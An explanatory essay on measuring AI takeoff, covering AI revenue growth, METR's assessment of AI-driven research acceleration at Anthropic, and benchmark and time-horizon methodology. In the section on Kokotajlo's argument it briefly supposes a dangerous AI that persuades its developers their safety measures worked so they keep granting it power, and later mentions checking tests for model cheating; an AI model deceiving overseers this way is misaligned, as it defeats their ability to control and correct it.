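AI companies' revenue has responded more quickly. Todd, in *Are the last 3 months the start of an AI acceleration?*, favours revenue as a measure of AI because it is harder to manipulate than a benchmark. *An update on AI's most important number* (You and Bye, 2026) adds up the run rates of OpenAI and Anthropic (their recent revenue extrapolated to a full year). The total tripled in 2024 and more than quadrupled in 2025. It then rose from $30 billion to $105 billion by August 2026.

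Revenue has kept growing since. Anthropic's run rate reached about $81 billion at the end of October, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Reports $81 Billion Run-Rate Revenue as of Oct. 31, 2026* (2026). Parekh (2026), in the late-November newsletter post *AI*, puts OpenAI's at about $70 billion. The combined total is five times what it was at the start of the year. Since August, it has grown at a rate of roughly fourfold a year, which is slower than in early 2026 but about as fast as in 2025. Anthropic warned in its filing that growth may slow sharply, according to Ehsan (2026) in *Anthropic Says Its Revenue Run Rate Jumped to an $81 Billion*.

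Revenue can grow because models get better or because more people start paying for existing models. You and Bye expect that revenue would keep rising for a while even if models stopped improving tomorrow. So fast revenue growth shows that the delay is not preventing all adoption, but it does not directly measure how fast AI is advancing.

The sums are also still tiny compared with the world economy. You and Bye estimate that the two companies' revenue in August was about 0.1 percent of world output. This year's whole increase, about $120 billion, is also roughly 0.1 percent. Customers may get much more value than they pay for, but nobody could detect an effect of that size in a world economy that grows by about 3 percent a year.

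You and Bye calculate that if revenue kept tripling every year, it would equal today's world economy in about six years. They call the extrapolation very naive, but it shows that within about six years, either revenue growth must slow or AI will have reshaped the economy.

### Could the decisive events come first?

Daniel Kokotajlo, who later co-wrote *AI 2027*, argued in 2020 that economic output is a poor guide to how close the world is to a catastrophe. He thought the most important point is when people lose most of their ability to reduce the risk from AI. This could easily come before growth accelerated, he thought, because the two need different abilities and different amounts of time.

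AI might change who holds power before it speeds up the whole economy, which would require it to do a great many jobs more cheaply than people. An AI that costs a million dollars a day could not do that, but it might still be worth the money to a political faction that wanted to gain power. Taking power can also be faster than economic growth, which requires new products and factories. Hernán Cortés conquered Mexico in about two years. A dangerous AI might not have to fight anyone. If it could persuade its developers that their safety measures had worked, they might keep giving it more power. Rival governments could also keep their best AI for themselves, so that it added little to output.

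Kokotajlo's historical example was European colonisation. By 1700 European powers ruled most of the Americas and dominated the oceans, decades before the Industrial Revolution and long before world output took off. A commenter replied that growth had already accelerated in the countries that mattered. Britain's population grew by about 0.4 percent a year between 1500 and 1700, nearly three times as fast as in the previous five centuries. Kokotajlo agreed that the example was weaker than it had seemed. It may therefore be better to look for early signs of a takeoff in the places where it would start, since they might not show up in world totals for a long time.

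Kokotajlo acknowledged that these scenarios were possibilities and did not prove that the danger would come first. Social effects are hard for anyone to forecast. *A guide to understanding AI as normal technology* reports that Kokotajlo's 2021 predictions about AI technology up to 2026 were remarkably accurate, while his predictions about its social effects mostly were not. That is a reason to distrust both detailed accounts of a takeover and confident claims that AI's effects will take decades.

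The journalist Derek Thompson pointed out that American growth was average and unemployment was below 5 percent. He agreed with Kapoor and Narayanan that the economic effects of AI looked normal, but he was much more worried about cyberattacks and biological weapons. In their May 2026 reply, they acknowledged that an attacker does not have to wait for organisations to adopt AI, and they recommended stronger defences throughout society. So even on their view, normal economic statistics are reassuring about jobs but not very informative about misuse.

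### Centuries of technology in a year, or hardly any change

Economic output leaves out much of what people want to know about a takeoff, such as whether a country could suddenly gain far better weapons. Cotra's measure, years of progress in physical technology per calendar year, covers that better. Cotra asks readers to apply it to a world where AI becomes able in 2028 to do all the intellectual work of scientists and engineers.

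Everyone has to assume the same date, so the answers reveal disagreements about takeoff that similar timelines can hide. Some expect AI to add perhaps half a percentage point to economic growth, or just to keep growth at 2 percent a little longer. Growing by 2.5 percent a year instead of 2 would make an economy only 5 percent larger after a decade. Others expect centuries' worth of new technology within a year.

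The answer affects almost every policy question. If technology advanced at its old pace, a country with a six-month lead in AI might gain a six-month lead in weapons. At 200 years of progress per year, it would gain a century's lead. Slowing down would also help much more at the faster pace. Cotra argues that even an extra year or two would help people absorb technology from 2100 before they had to deal with technology from 2200.

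### Would it count as slow by Christiano's test?

Christiano calls a takeoff slow if world output doubles over a four-year period before it first doubles in a single year. At the end of 2026, neither appears close. For a four-year doubling to be complete by the end of 2028, output would have to grow by about 37 percent in each of 2027 and 2028. Completing one by the end of 2030 would still take growth of about 19 percent a year for four years, starting in January 2027.

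If superintelligence arrived in 2028 while output was still growing by 3 percent a year, and output then doubled within a year, the takeoff would be fast by the leading gradualist's definition, however smoothly the models had improved beforehand. But if the bottlenecks persisted after superintelligence arrived, output might double over four years before it doubled in one, and the takeoff would count as slow.

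The result can also depend on fairly small differences in growth rates. Suppose AI adds a thousandth to world output today and the rest of the economy grows by 3 percent a year. If AI's contribution triples every year, the first four-year doubling is complete after about 6.2 years and the first one-year doubling begins about two months later, so the takeoff narrowly counts as slow. If AI's contribution quadruples every year, the one-year doubling begins after about 4.6 years, about four months before the four-year doubling is complete, so the takeoff counts as fast.

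## Is AI research already speeding up inside the companies?

In a takeoff, AI would first speed up the building of better AI inside the AI companies, so their research would change noticeably even if the world economy looked ordinary until late. Until recently, almost everything outsiders knew about this research came from the companies themselves. In November 2026 METR, the nonprofit that produces the best-known time-horizon estimates, reported that Anthropic was improving its models about twice as fast as before. A few weeks earlier, Google DeepMind had reported no significant speed-up in its own progress.

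### Eleven weeks at Anthropic

METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) draws on eleven weeks of access, from 12 August to 29 October. The team had the equivalent of about two and a half full-time people and did about fifteen staff interviews, according to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026).

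The team also studied data that companies normally keep private. Anthropic provided benchmark scores for models it had never released, measurements from the main stages of training, staff numbers, and forecasts of how a future model would perform. METR neither requested nor received access to the unreleased models (Brinsa 2026, *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted*), so it relied on Anthropic's records of their capabilities.

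*Anthropic is rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls* (Chan and Huamani, 2026) reports that METR is funded by donations and takes no payment from the companies it assesses, although they give it free use of their models. One member of the team had turned down a job offer from Anthropic. METR disclosed this and had a colleague without the conflict review that person's work.

Most of the METR team concluded that Anthropic was probably improving its models about twice as fast in October 2026 as it had between March 2024 and October 2025. METR would not be surprised if the true figure were closer to 1.3 or 3 times. The conclusion covers only tasks where someone can state the goal clearly and grade the result, such as making a program run faster. METR is unsure how far the gains carry over to less clearly defined tasks, such as deciding which experiment deserves a month of work.

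The main evidence Anthropic could publish is the AECI, its version of the Epoch Capabilities Index. Since October 2025, scores have risen 1.9 times as fast as before.

One researcher told METR that people used to skip some experiments because each idea took a day or two to program, and that with AI's help they now try far more of them. But AI could not yet make highly significant contributions on its own to the most important parts of training, where researchers had seen only "signs of life". The speed-up therefore comes mostly from people working with AI, and Anthropic has not handed its research over to its models.

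### How reliable is the estimate?

METR gives a 95 percent confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8 for the AECI figure, but the interval covers only the uncertainty in each model's score. The result also depends on which models METR includes and how hard it assumes the benchmark tasks are. Other reasonable choices give anything from 1.1, which would mean almost no acceleration, to 2.9. According to Brinsa, most of these alternatives fit the data about equally well. The estimate is probably this sensitive partly because Anthropic's best models now solve most of the tasks on many benchmarks, so their scores depend on a few very hard tasks and on how hard METR assumes those tasks are.

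When METR includes models from other developers, the estimate falls to 1.4. METR leaves two possibilities open. Anthropic's earlier figures may have been too low, which would make its later progress look faster than it was. Or Anthropic may tune its models to benchmarks less than its rivals do, in which case the comparison would understate its progress.

The measured acceleration also depends on the comparison period. Anthropic may have progressed relatively slowly before late 2025, which would exaggerate the later change. Epoch AI's public index showed fast progress across the industry in the same period, which may partly explain why the acceleration looks smaller when other companies are included.

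The AECI was only part of METR's evidence, and probably not the best part. Anthropic could redact anything not already public, and it removed a majority of the evidence that METR had found most informative. The missing material includes estimates of algorithmic progress and details of bottlenecks and forecasts. METR could state its main conclusions freely and say where a redaction mattered, but it acknowledged that readers have to rely on its judgement more than is ideal.

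Sam McCandlish, an Anthropic co-founder, agreed that the redactions made the work harder to check, but argued that the details could show other companies how to go faster. That is plausible, since a rival would want a method for speeding up AI research, so this kind of evidence may become harder to publish as it becomes more important. Anthropic also limited the assessment by dropping a planned check of how it divided its computing power between improving capabilities and safety. It did so midway through the assessment, before METR had reached any conclusion on the question.

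Anthropic's own estimates were close to METR's. Its risk report, published in August, described the effect of AI on its research as significant but less than a doubling. Brinsa reports that the central estimate in the private version was just below a factor of two. Anthropic thought this was more likely too high than too low, but considered a figure above two plausible. METR used figures in the private version to calculate an acceleration of 1.97 from one of the company's leading indicators.

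The difference between 1.97 and 2 matters because Anthropic's safety policy has a threshold at 2. According to Cotra's *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now* (2026), Anthropic reaches the threshold when its progress is at least twice the fastest rate it sustained before AI contributed much, and AI is plausibly the cause. In its filing to sell shares to the public, Anthropic said that it "may imminently meet" the threshold. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agrees with the company that the risk of catastrophe from its July models was low, but finds it plausible that they had already crossed the threshold. Cotra, who works at METR but did not take part in the review, thinks Anthropic has already met it.

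### What the public models leave out

People who had access only to Anthropic's public models could reasonably have missed the acceleration. Mowshowitz (2026), in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, accepts that the public record supports another reading, that progress jumped once, with Mythos, and otherwise continued at its old rate. He had always doubted this reading but thought it was reasonable.

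The two readings imply very different future gains. Suppose an index that has been rising by 15 points a year rises by 29 in one year. If the rate has really doubled, the index should gain about 29 points the next year too. But if the company made its usual 15 points of progress plus a one-off gain of 14, the index should gain only 15 the next year. The score at the end of the 29-point year is the same in both cases.

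The jump in capability with Mythos was plausibly a one-off. Mythos reportedly belonged to a new tier of models, larger than Anthropic's Opus models, and a company can't add a larger tier every few months. If size explained most of the jump, progress would return to its earlier pace afterward.

Only models built after the jump can show whether a company has returned to its old trend or moved to a faster one. If the jump came halfway through the year, the company would gain 7 or 8 points in the remaining six months on the old trend and 14 or 15 on the faster one. That difference is hard to see in a handful of releases, especially when some are smaller, cheaper models that don't represent the company's best work.

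Unreleased models provide more data for those months. To put them on the same timeline as public models, METR used the date each became available to most Anthropic employees. With the newer unreleased models included, a lasting change in the rate looks more plausible than a single jump. Mowshowitz argues that a single jump can no longer explain the results, and that the new data raise the estimated acceleration from about 1.7 to about 1.9.

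dprkay (2026), in *dprkay's Shortform*, is more cautious. This LessWrong user redrew METR's graph in several ways and agrees that a jump alone does not fit. But a jump at Mythos followed by progress at 1.63 times the old rate fits quite well. In that case the acceleration is real but smaller than METR's main estimate, and part of the past year's gain will not repeat itself.

dprkay also noticed that two of the unreleased models share dates with public ones and differ from them by only 1.6 or 1.7 points. At the current trend of 29 points a year, that is about three weeks of progress. On those dates, at least, Anthropic was not hiding a vastly better model. The unreleased models seem to matter mainly because they add recent data to a short record, and a few extra points can change an estimate of the slope a good deal.

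An outsider who followed every release in 2026 could have seen one unusually large step among ordinary ones and concluded that the underlying rate of progress had not changed. The internal data make that conclusion unlikely, though they do not rule out that Mythos was partly a one-off.

### How much of the acceleration comes from AI?

A company can speed up for reasons unrelated to a feedback loop, such as hiring more people or buying more chips. METR is confident that faster growth in training compute did not cause the acceleration. It thinks that factors other than AI probably played a large part when the acceleration began in late 2025, but that AI accounted for most of it by October 2026. It tentatively puts AI's share at about 80 percent.

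AI's contribution to the acceleration is less certain than the acceleration itself. Anthropic's staff had no consensus on how much of the speed-up came from AI, and one researcher said hiring was probably the biggest factor. Anthropic also redacted METR's reasons for crediting AI.

If METR is right, AI must be helping researchers far more than a doubling suggests. Ajeya Cotra argues this using effective compute. Suppose that training compute and algorithmic efficiency each normally triple in a year, so effective compute grows ninefold. Making progress twice as fast means fitting two such years into one, which is 81-fold growth. If training compute still only triples, algorithms have to become 27 times as efficient, which is three normal years of algorithmic progress in one year.

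The factor by which algorithmic progress has to speed up is a little lower if algorithms normally contribute more than half of the progress. It is 2.5 if they contribute two-thirds. Cotra's range is 2.5 to 3, but she widens it to 2 to 3 because the speed-up may be smaller than METR estimates and AI may not have caused all of it.

Better algorithms also take more than researchers' time. Someone has to test the ideas, and the tests use computing power. Cotra assumes that labour and computing power for experiments matter equally, in the sense that

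algorithmic progress = √(labour × experiment compute)

If computing power stays on its old trend, researchers have to do four times as much work to double algorithmic progress, and nine times as much to triple it. This multiple is called the labour uplift, which is how many times faster researchers work with AI than without it.

Faster progress also uses up the easy ideas sooner. After a year of tripled algorithmic progress, researchers face problems they would otherwise have met two years later, but the company has had only one year to hire people to deal with them. The uplift therefore has to keep growing to maintain the faster pace. Cotra concludes that it may now have to be about 10, though she says much more or much less is plausible.

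Cotra compares an uplift of 10 to everyone at Anthropic living through ten days for each day that passes outside. They would think, read, type and hold meetings ten times as fast, but a training run would take as long as before. This is different from having ten times as many researchers, who would get in each other's way.

This calculation greatly magnifies any error in METR's estimate. The table repeats it for several values, assuming that AI caused all of the acceleration and that algorithms normally contribute between half and two-thirds of progress. It leaves out the extra uplift needed as ideas get harder to find.

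| Speed of overall progress | Speed of algorithmic progress | Labour uplift |
|---|---|---|
| 1.3 times | 1.5 to 1.6 times | 2.1 to 2.6 |
| 1.4 times | 1.6 to 1.8 times | 2.6 to 3.2 |
| 2 times | 2.5 to 3 times | 6 to 9 |
| 3 times | 4 to 5 times | 16 to 25 |

METR would not be surprised by any value from 1.3 to 3, so the corresponding figure could be anywhere from about 2 to 25. Cotra's figure of 10 is what a doubling of progress would imply, so it adds no evidence that progress has doubled.

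Tadepalli (2026), in *R&D compute explains much of Anthropic's acceleration*, challenges the assumption about computing power. If AI lets researchers test many more ideas, a sensible company will buy more computing power for experiments. METR ruled out faster growth in the computing power used for training, but a company can expand its experiments without enlarging its main training runs. Using a formula much like Cotra's, with slightly more weight on labour, Tadepalli finds that AI's direct share of the acceleration falls below 50 percent once this extra computing power is counted.

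Researchers would also need to be only three times as productive, rather than nine, because in either formula tripling both labour and experiment compute triples algorithmic progress. Tadepalli infers the extra compute from Anthropic's incentives, which is weaker evidence than a measurement, though the incentive is strong. Even if he is right, AI may still be the indirect cause, because the extra experiments were worth paying for only once AI could help prepare them. The difference matters more for the future, because a speed-up that depends on buying chips is limited by the supply of chips, while one that comes from AI labour alone could continue faster.

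### What staff say and how much code they produce

Cotra points out that an uplift of 10 is close to what Anthropic's staff report. In informal emoji polls on the company's Slack in October, they said the best internal model made them about 12 times as fast on average. METR treated this as very loose evidence.

It had good reasons. METR (2026) had criticised Anthropic in May for relying on a staff survey in its February risk report. The problems included the survey's sample size, its framing and how finely its questions distinguished between answers. METR's own research had also shown that well-calibrated answers to such questions are hard to get.

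An answer of "12 times" is also ambiguous. Someone may be thinking only of the tasks they now give to AI, some of which they would never have done without it. When an earlier Anthropic survey produced a figure of 4, AI safety researcher Ryan Greenblatt, who wrote Redwood Research's *If Mythos actually made Anthropic employees 4x more productive*, asked what exactly the company meant. He suggested a strict test of whether Anthropic would be equally happy if its technical staff had no AI but got four hours of work done in every hour, in meetings as well as in coding. He thought it very unlikely that AI was already that useful.

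By the arithmetic in the table, a true uplift of 4 would make overall progress about 1.5 to 1.7 times as fast. According to Mowshowitz, Greenblatt had expected a speed-up of only 1.15 to 1.3 times for the year. METR's estimate is well above that, so the doubters may have underestimated AI's effect even if they were right to distrust the survey.

Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* reports that in the second quarter of 2026, engineers produced eight times as much code per day as in earlier years. The company says this figure almost certainly overstates the productivity gain, because it measures the quantity of code and not its quality.

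Kwa (2026) estimated what the figure implies about research. Coding is only part of a researcher's job, so eight times as much code does not mean eight times as much research. But if the new code is as good as the old and no more verbose, every model that Kwa tried implies that coding agents alone made researchers more than twice as fast. Suppose, for example, that research output is proportional to the cube root of the amount of code. Eight times as much code would then double output if everything else stayed the same.

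Some of Kwa's colleagues at METR disagree, and the assumption about quality looks weaker for later figures. In October, Infobae reported from Anthropic's filing that daily code per engineer in the third quarter was more than 45 times its 2024 level. The baselines differ a little, but code output seems to have grown about fivefold within a quarter. Nothing METR found suggests that research sped up fivefold in those months. Once AI makes code very easy to produce, people probably ask for a lot of code they would not otherwise have bothered to write.

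A controlled experiment avoids both problems. METR's *Measuring AI Uplift on a Fixed Research Task* (2026) describes a pilot that randomly assigned participants to work with either Fable 5 or the older Opus 4.6. Everyone had eight hours of active work to make the same fine-tuning script, a program that gives an existing model extra training, run faster. People with Fable 5 needed about 4.4 hours to match what those with Opus 4.6 achieved in eight, a speed-up of 1.8 times.

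This is a large gain for two models released about four months apart. The experiment compares one AI with another, and the gain over working without AI is probably even larger. But it covers only one task with an easily measured goal, the kind of task AI tends to help with most. Choosing the task for a research project and deciding what to do when it fails might have sped up much less.

### How much of the work AI does

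Anthropic and OpenAI also publish figures on how much of their work AI can do. The earlier Anthropic figures on code and coding tests come from Tom's Hardware, and the later figure on code comes from Infobae's report on the company's filing. Anthropic estimated how much of its research Claude leads in a September 2026 post on measuring the pace of AI development. OpenAI published its figures in November, in *Research acceleration: The jagged frontier*.

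| Measure | Earlier | Later |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic's code written by Claude | over 80% (June 2026) | over 90% (September 2026) |
| Success on Anthropic's hardest, least specified coding tasks | 26% (November 2025) | 76% (May 2026) |
| Speed-up that Claude achieves in a test on training code | about 3 times (May 2025) | about 52 times (April 2026) |
| Anthropic's AI research and development led by Claude | under 1% (February 2026) | 26% (August 2026) |
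| OpenAI research tasks of two to four hours that agents complete unaided | 23% (March 2026) | 46% (October 2026) |

All of these figures have risen quickly, but none directly measures the speed of research. If Claude led 26 percent of the work and that work took no human time, people would still have to do the other 74 percent. The whole would go about 1.35 times as fast, unless AI also helped with the rest. AI does help with the rest at Anthropic, but the share of work that Claude leads doesn't measure how much. Anthropic also used its own models to rate who led each piece of work, and people still supervised the work.

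Success rates also vary widely between tasks. OpenAI's agents succeeded 79 percent of the time at monitoring training runs but only 25 percent of the time at writing the code that serves models to users. These rates cover only tasks that researchers chose to give the agents. Researchers may hand over harder tasks as they come to trust the agents, so the success rate could rise more slowly than the agents' ability.

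OpenAI's spending is further evidence that its researchers find AI useful. The median researcher used $2,400 worth of AI a day at list prices, or about $600,000 over 250 working days. OpenAI pays less than list price to run its own models, but it could use that computing power for other things, such as serving paying customers. The company says it has achieved its goal of building an "automated research intern", and hopes to have a fully automated AI researcher by March 2028. Its record of pretraining loss, which measures how well its base models predict text, also suggests faster progress since early 2026.

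### Google DeepMind's different answer

In October 2026 Google DeepMind reported finding no significant acceleration. According to Decrypt's *Google Says AI Isn't Building Itself Yet*, the company's internal capability index had risen at a steady rate even though AI wrote most of its production code. People still had to steer or contribute to about 88 percent of code changes. This suggests that the share of code AI writes is not a reliable measure of how fast research is going.

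The recent model Gemini 4 Argon scored above DeepMind's trend, and the company attributed this to more computing power and organisational investment. Mantell and Stewart (2026), in *The Epoch Brief*, reported that Argon scored 166 on the public ECI, level with Claude Fable 5.1, and that Gemini was closer to the frontier than at any time since February. So a company can catch up with its rivals and beat its own trend without AI speeding up its research.

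Five or six weeks later, Koray Kavukcuoglu, one of DeepMind's leaders, seemed to give a different account. In an interview that The News International published on 29 November, he called recursive self-improvement a major factor in the lab's recent gains.

The two statements may be compatible. Each improvement is usually harder to find than the last, so a lab has to keep adding people or computing power to maintain its pace. If AI now supplies part of that extra effort, it could be a major factor in the gains even though the pace stays the same. Or AI may have begun to help much more in those few weeks, or Kavukcuoglu may have been describing individual projects where it had made a large difference.

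DeepMind's report and METR's can both be right, because the two organisations studied different companies. Anthropic may have got more out of AI in its research than other companies did, which would also fit the lower estimate METR gets when it includes other developers' models. If so, an industry-wide average would understate the acceleration at the company where it is strongest. If that company kept improving twice as fast as its rivals, its lead would grow each year by as much progress as they make in a year.

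## How soon would measurements show an acceleration?

METR published its estimate for Anthropic about a year after the acceleration had begun, even though it could study the company's private records. Most people have only the results of public tests on public models. Those tests can miss an acceleration, or seem to show one that never happened, because scores do not rise at the same rate as ability.

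### Steady ability, sudden scores

In 2022 Jason Wei and colleagues collected cases of what they called emergent abilities. On tasks such as adding three-digit numbers, small language models scored close to zero and somewhat larger ones did little better, but beyond a certain size the scores rose sharply. A year later Rylan Schaeffer and colleagues argued that many of these jumps came from how researchers had scored the answers.

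Suppose a test consists of sums with ten-digit answers, and a model gets credit for an answer only if every digit is right. If it gets each digit right half the time, it scores 0.1 percent. At 80 percent accuracy per digit it scores 11 percent, at 90 percent it scores 35 percent, and at 99 percent it scores 90 percent. Scoring each digit separately would show steady improvement in the same answers.

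This explains many of the jumps, but they still matter, because a person who needs a sum can't use an answer with only nine correct digits. Researchers still can't predict when a particular ability will appear, even if they can forecast the smoother measures underneath. OpenAI published one such measure in November 2026. *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence* (Mowshowitz, 2026) quotes Yudkowsky's response that "not one soul upon the Earth" had predicted which capabilities would appear at which levels of that measure.

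Scores on ARC-AGI-3, a reasoning test made of unfamiliar interactive puzzles, rose even faster. When the ARC Prize Foundation launched the test in March 2026, the leading models scored under 1 percent. In November, GPT-6.2 Astra scored 70.3 percent on the standard setup and 100 percent on a setup adapted for OpenAI's models.

Nobody knows how the underlying ability grew in between, but a simple illustration shows how misleading the scores could be. Suppose that the best score was 1 percent in March, that the score is an S-shaped function of ability, and that ability rose at a constant rate. The odds of solving a puzzle would then grow nearly fourfold every two months:

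| Month | Score if ability rises steadily | Gain in two months |
|---|---|---|
| March 2026 | 1% | |
| May | 4% | 3 points |
| July | 13% | 10 points |
| September | 38% | 24 points |
| November | 70% | 33 points |
| January 2027 | 90% | 20 points |
| March 2027 | 97% | 7 points |

Halfway between March and November, the score would have been only about 13 percent. A plot of these scores would show a sharp acceleration in the summer and autumn of 2026 and a slowdown in the new year, even though ability rose by the same amount every two months.

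Plotting the logarithm of the odds instead of the score would straighten this curve, but it would still not give a true scale of ability. *General capability—and capabilities generally—have no good y-axis* gives the example of someone whose chance of beating you on a maths test rises from 50 to 73 to 88 percent. The logarithm of the odds rises by the same amount each time, but the person's mathematical ability need not.

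### Three months to notice

Combining many tests, as Epoch AI's capabilities index does, avoids some of these problems. Ho, Denain and colleagues (2025), in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, give the mathematics behind the index. They assume that

score = σ(α × (C − D))

where C is the model's capability, D is the benchmark's difficulty, and σ is an S-shaped curve from 0 to 100 percent. A model whose capability equals the difficulty scores 50 percent. The slope α is large when a benchmark's tasks are all about equally hard, so that scores go from low to high within a narrow range of capability.

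A computer then finds the values of C, D and α that best fit the known scores. Ho and colleagues used 1,324 scores from 179 models on 38 benchmarks. The method can compare two models that never took the same test, as long as other models' scores link the tests they did take. The calculation doesn't use release dates, yet the capability of the best models rose in a roughly straight line, by about 0.55 units a year, which is about the gap between GPT-4.5 and GPT-5.

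Ho and colleagues tested how soon the method would reveal an acceleration by trying it on artificial data, where they knew exactly when the pace changed. They could detect a doubling of the pace among frontier models about three months after it started. They also checked for false positives, in which the method finds an acceleration in data that contain none.

Three months is quick, considering how small the difference is by then. At double the usual pace, the best model would be only about 0.14 units ahead of the old trend, which is the gap between o3 and GPT-5. The ten best models at the time were all within about 0.2 units of each other.

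Real data are harder to work with than artificial data. Developers specialise, so Claude models did better than the formula predicts on a coding test and worse on one that uses images. Few models have scored well on the newest and hardest benchmarks, where a takeoff would show up first, so estimates of those benchmarks' difficulty are uncertain and probably too high.

If measurements take three months to show an acceleration, people would have 33 months left to respond in a three-year takeoff and nine months in a one-year takeoff. A three-month takeoff would already be over. An increase much larger than a doubling should be detectable sooner, but only if companies release new models to test in that time.

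A gradual acceleration gives less warning. Suppose capability doubles ten times in a one-year takeoff, with each doubling taking half as long as the one before. In the artificial case, doubling the starting pace would put capability about a third of a doubling ahead of the old trend after three months. In this gradual takeoff, the same gap takes about six and a half months to appear. By then capability has only slightly more than doubled, and almost nine of the ten doublings are still to come in the remaining five and a half months.

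Testing takes time too. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* says that one evaluation usually takes at least one or two weeks, partly because people have to check whether the model cheated. METR doesn't have the staff to test every release, and in mid-2026 it still listed no estimate for GPT-5.5 or Claude Opus 4.7. Any time a company spends using a model internally before release adds to the delay.

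The acceleration of 2024 took far longer than three months to establish. Epoch AI reported it only after about two years of faster progress, partly because nobody had built the index when the acceleration began. Epoch AI's *Have AI capabilities accelerated?* found that progress sped up on other measures around the time reasoning models arrived, but not on an index based on WeirdML V2. That test gives a model only five attempts to submit working code and no outside tools, unlike the tasks developers had been training their models to do.

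This means some of the acceleration may come from the choice of tests. Researchers often design benchmarks around tasks that models are just beginning to manage, and developers then train their models on similar tasks. *General capability—and capabilities generally—have no good y-axis* suggests that the capabilities index and METR's time horizon might both have sped up in 2024 for a shared reason of this kind. Their agreement is therefore weaker evidence than if the two measures were independent.

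Even a real acceleration may not be the start of a takeoff. The thread *nostalgebraist's Shortform* (begun in 2024) breaks the public index down by company. OpenAI's rate of improvement roughly doubled in 2024, when reasoning models arrived, while Anthropic's did not change. Anthropic's rate then roughly doubled in late 2025. The second doubling did not come on top of the first, so the best models in the industry did not speed up twice. nostalgebraist suspects that Anthropic simply got the benefits of large-scale reasoning training a year later than OpenAI.

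That fits METR's view of how Anthropic's acceleration began, but it fits less well with METR's conclusion that AI accounted for most of the acceleration by October 2026. The public index would have shown the same change in slope under either explanation.

### Time horizons and the S-curve

METR's time horizon has the longest record of any measure used to argue that progress is speeding up. METR's *Time Horizon 1.1* (2026), published in January, replaced the original set of 170 tasks with a set of 228 and recalculated how long the horizon takes to double:

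| Models released | Doubling time, old tasks | Doubling time, new tasks |
|---|---|---|
| 2019–2025 | 196 days | 196 days |
| Since 2023 | 165 days | 131 days |
| Since 2024 | 109 days | 89 days |

METR did not retest the oldest models, so the first row uses their old estimates in both columns. Progress has been faster in recent years on both sets of tasks. Doubling every 196 days means 3.6-fold growth a year, while doubling every 89 days means 17-fold growth.

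The choice of tasks also affects the measured trend. When METR switched to a new set, its estimates for two versions of GPT-4 fell by 35 and 57 percent, while its estimate for GPT-5 rose by 55 percent. These changes steepened the trend, although the models were the same. METR thinks the new set is better overall, but only 5 of its 31 tasks of eight hours or longer have times measured with people, and the rest have estimated times.

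*Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend* (ErnestScribbler, 2026) tests how much such uncertainties matter by reworking the analysis to allow for failed human attempts and for tasks that few people had tried. Counting the failures raises the horizons by 28 to 47 percent, and a systematic error in the human times could change them by a factor of 2.3. But the doubling time never changes by more than 10 percent, because an error that affects every model equally shifts the trend line without changing its slope. METR's *Impact of modelling assumptions on time horizon results* (2026) also finds that some choices have fairly small effects. For example, capping tasks at eight hours lowers the horizons by 10 to 15 percent.

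So the trend is more reliable than any single horizon, at least for this kind of task. But ErnestScribbler could not rule out that METR may have given harder tasks to more skilled people, which would bias the slope of the trend.

A reliable trend can still end. *METR Time Horizons*, a post about the new estimates, attributed the fast pace since 2024 to reinforcement learning, in which developers train a model by rewarding successful answers. Companies had started with little of it and could increase it quickly. The post predicted that growth would slow again in 2026 or 2027, once reinforcement learning used a sizeable share of the companies' computing power.

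In *Are AI Capabilities Increasing Exponentially?* (February 2026), Ge, Bastani and Bastani fitted an S-curve to METR's estimates for 15 leading models, from GPT-2 in 2019 to GPT-5.1-Codex-Max in November 2025. The curve's turning point, after which growth slows, was 6 June 2025, eight months before the paper appeared.

The S-curve matched the data much more closely than METR's exponential, with an average squared error of 27 against 340, but Ge and colleagues acknowledged that the two numbers are not directly comparable. METR fits the logarithm of the horizon, so an error of a factor of two counts the same whether a model's horizon is five minutes or five hours. Ge and colleagues fitted the horizon in minutes, so their curve depends mostly on the last few models.

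An S-curve of this kind reaches half its maximum at its turning point. METR's estimates at the time were 94 minutes for o3, released in April 2025, and 109 minutes for Grok 4, released in July, so the maximum must have been about three and a half hours. METR had already published an estimate of 4 hours 49 minutes for Claude Opus 4.5 in December, though with a very wide margin of error. Opus 4.6 then reached about 14 hours, four times the maximum, and Todd estimated from Anthropic's index that Mythos would reach about 40 hours, longer than any task in the test. The new tasks raised the estimates somewhat, but by far too little to explain why they exceeded the curve's maximum.

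Ge and colleagues also proposed a model that multiplies two S-curves, one for the base model, which learns from predicting huge amounts of text, and one for the later training that teaches it to reason. They estimated that growth in base models began to slow in November 2024 and that growth in reasoning would begin to slow in June 2026. They proved that a product of several such curves, spaced out in time, grows roughly exponentially until the last one levels off. So what looks like one smooth exponential could be the result of a series of inventions, each of which eventually stops adding gains, and the exponential growth would end if new inventions stopped arriving.

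They said they aimed to show how fragile exponential forecasts are, and that continued exponential growth was also plausible. On the S-curve, METR replied that the horizon's growth showed no sign of slowing. The early part of an S-curve looks like an exponential, much as a hyperbola does during its first doubling, so tiny differences in the data can produce very different fitted maximums. METR was right about the fitted dates, as later models have confirmed. But its reply doesn't answer the point about inventions, because a trend sustained by a series of inventions looks the same until one fails to arrive.

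### OpenAI's loss record

Ge and colleagues were probably right that base models had stalled, at least at OpenAI. The evidence is *Perplexity and Intelligence*, published in November 2026, in which the company's chief scientist, Pachocki (2026), gives the pretraining loss of OpenAI's models since GPT-3.5. Loss is low when a model gives a high probability to the piece of text that comes next. Perplexity converts loss into the number of equally likely options the model is in effect choosing between. Pachocki argued that progress at this kind of prediction is the key to understanding progress in AI.

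According to Mowshowitz, the record shows little difference between GPT-4 and GPT-5.2, released almost three years later. Yet models became far more capable in those years. *The Case Against a Single AI Speed Limit* (Lorica, 2026) compares GPT-4o with o3, which had about the same pretraining loss. GPT-4o had a capability score of 127 and a time horizon of about five minutes on METR's new tasks, while o3 had a score of 149 and a time horizon of about two hours. Much of that gain came from reinforcement learning, which happens after pretraining and so does not affect the loss.

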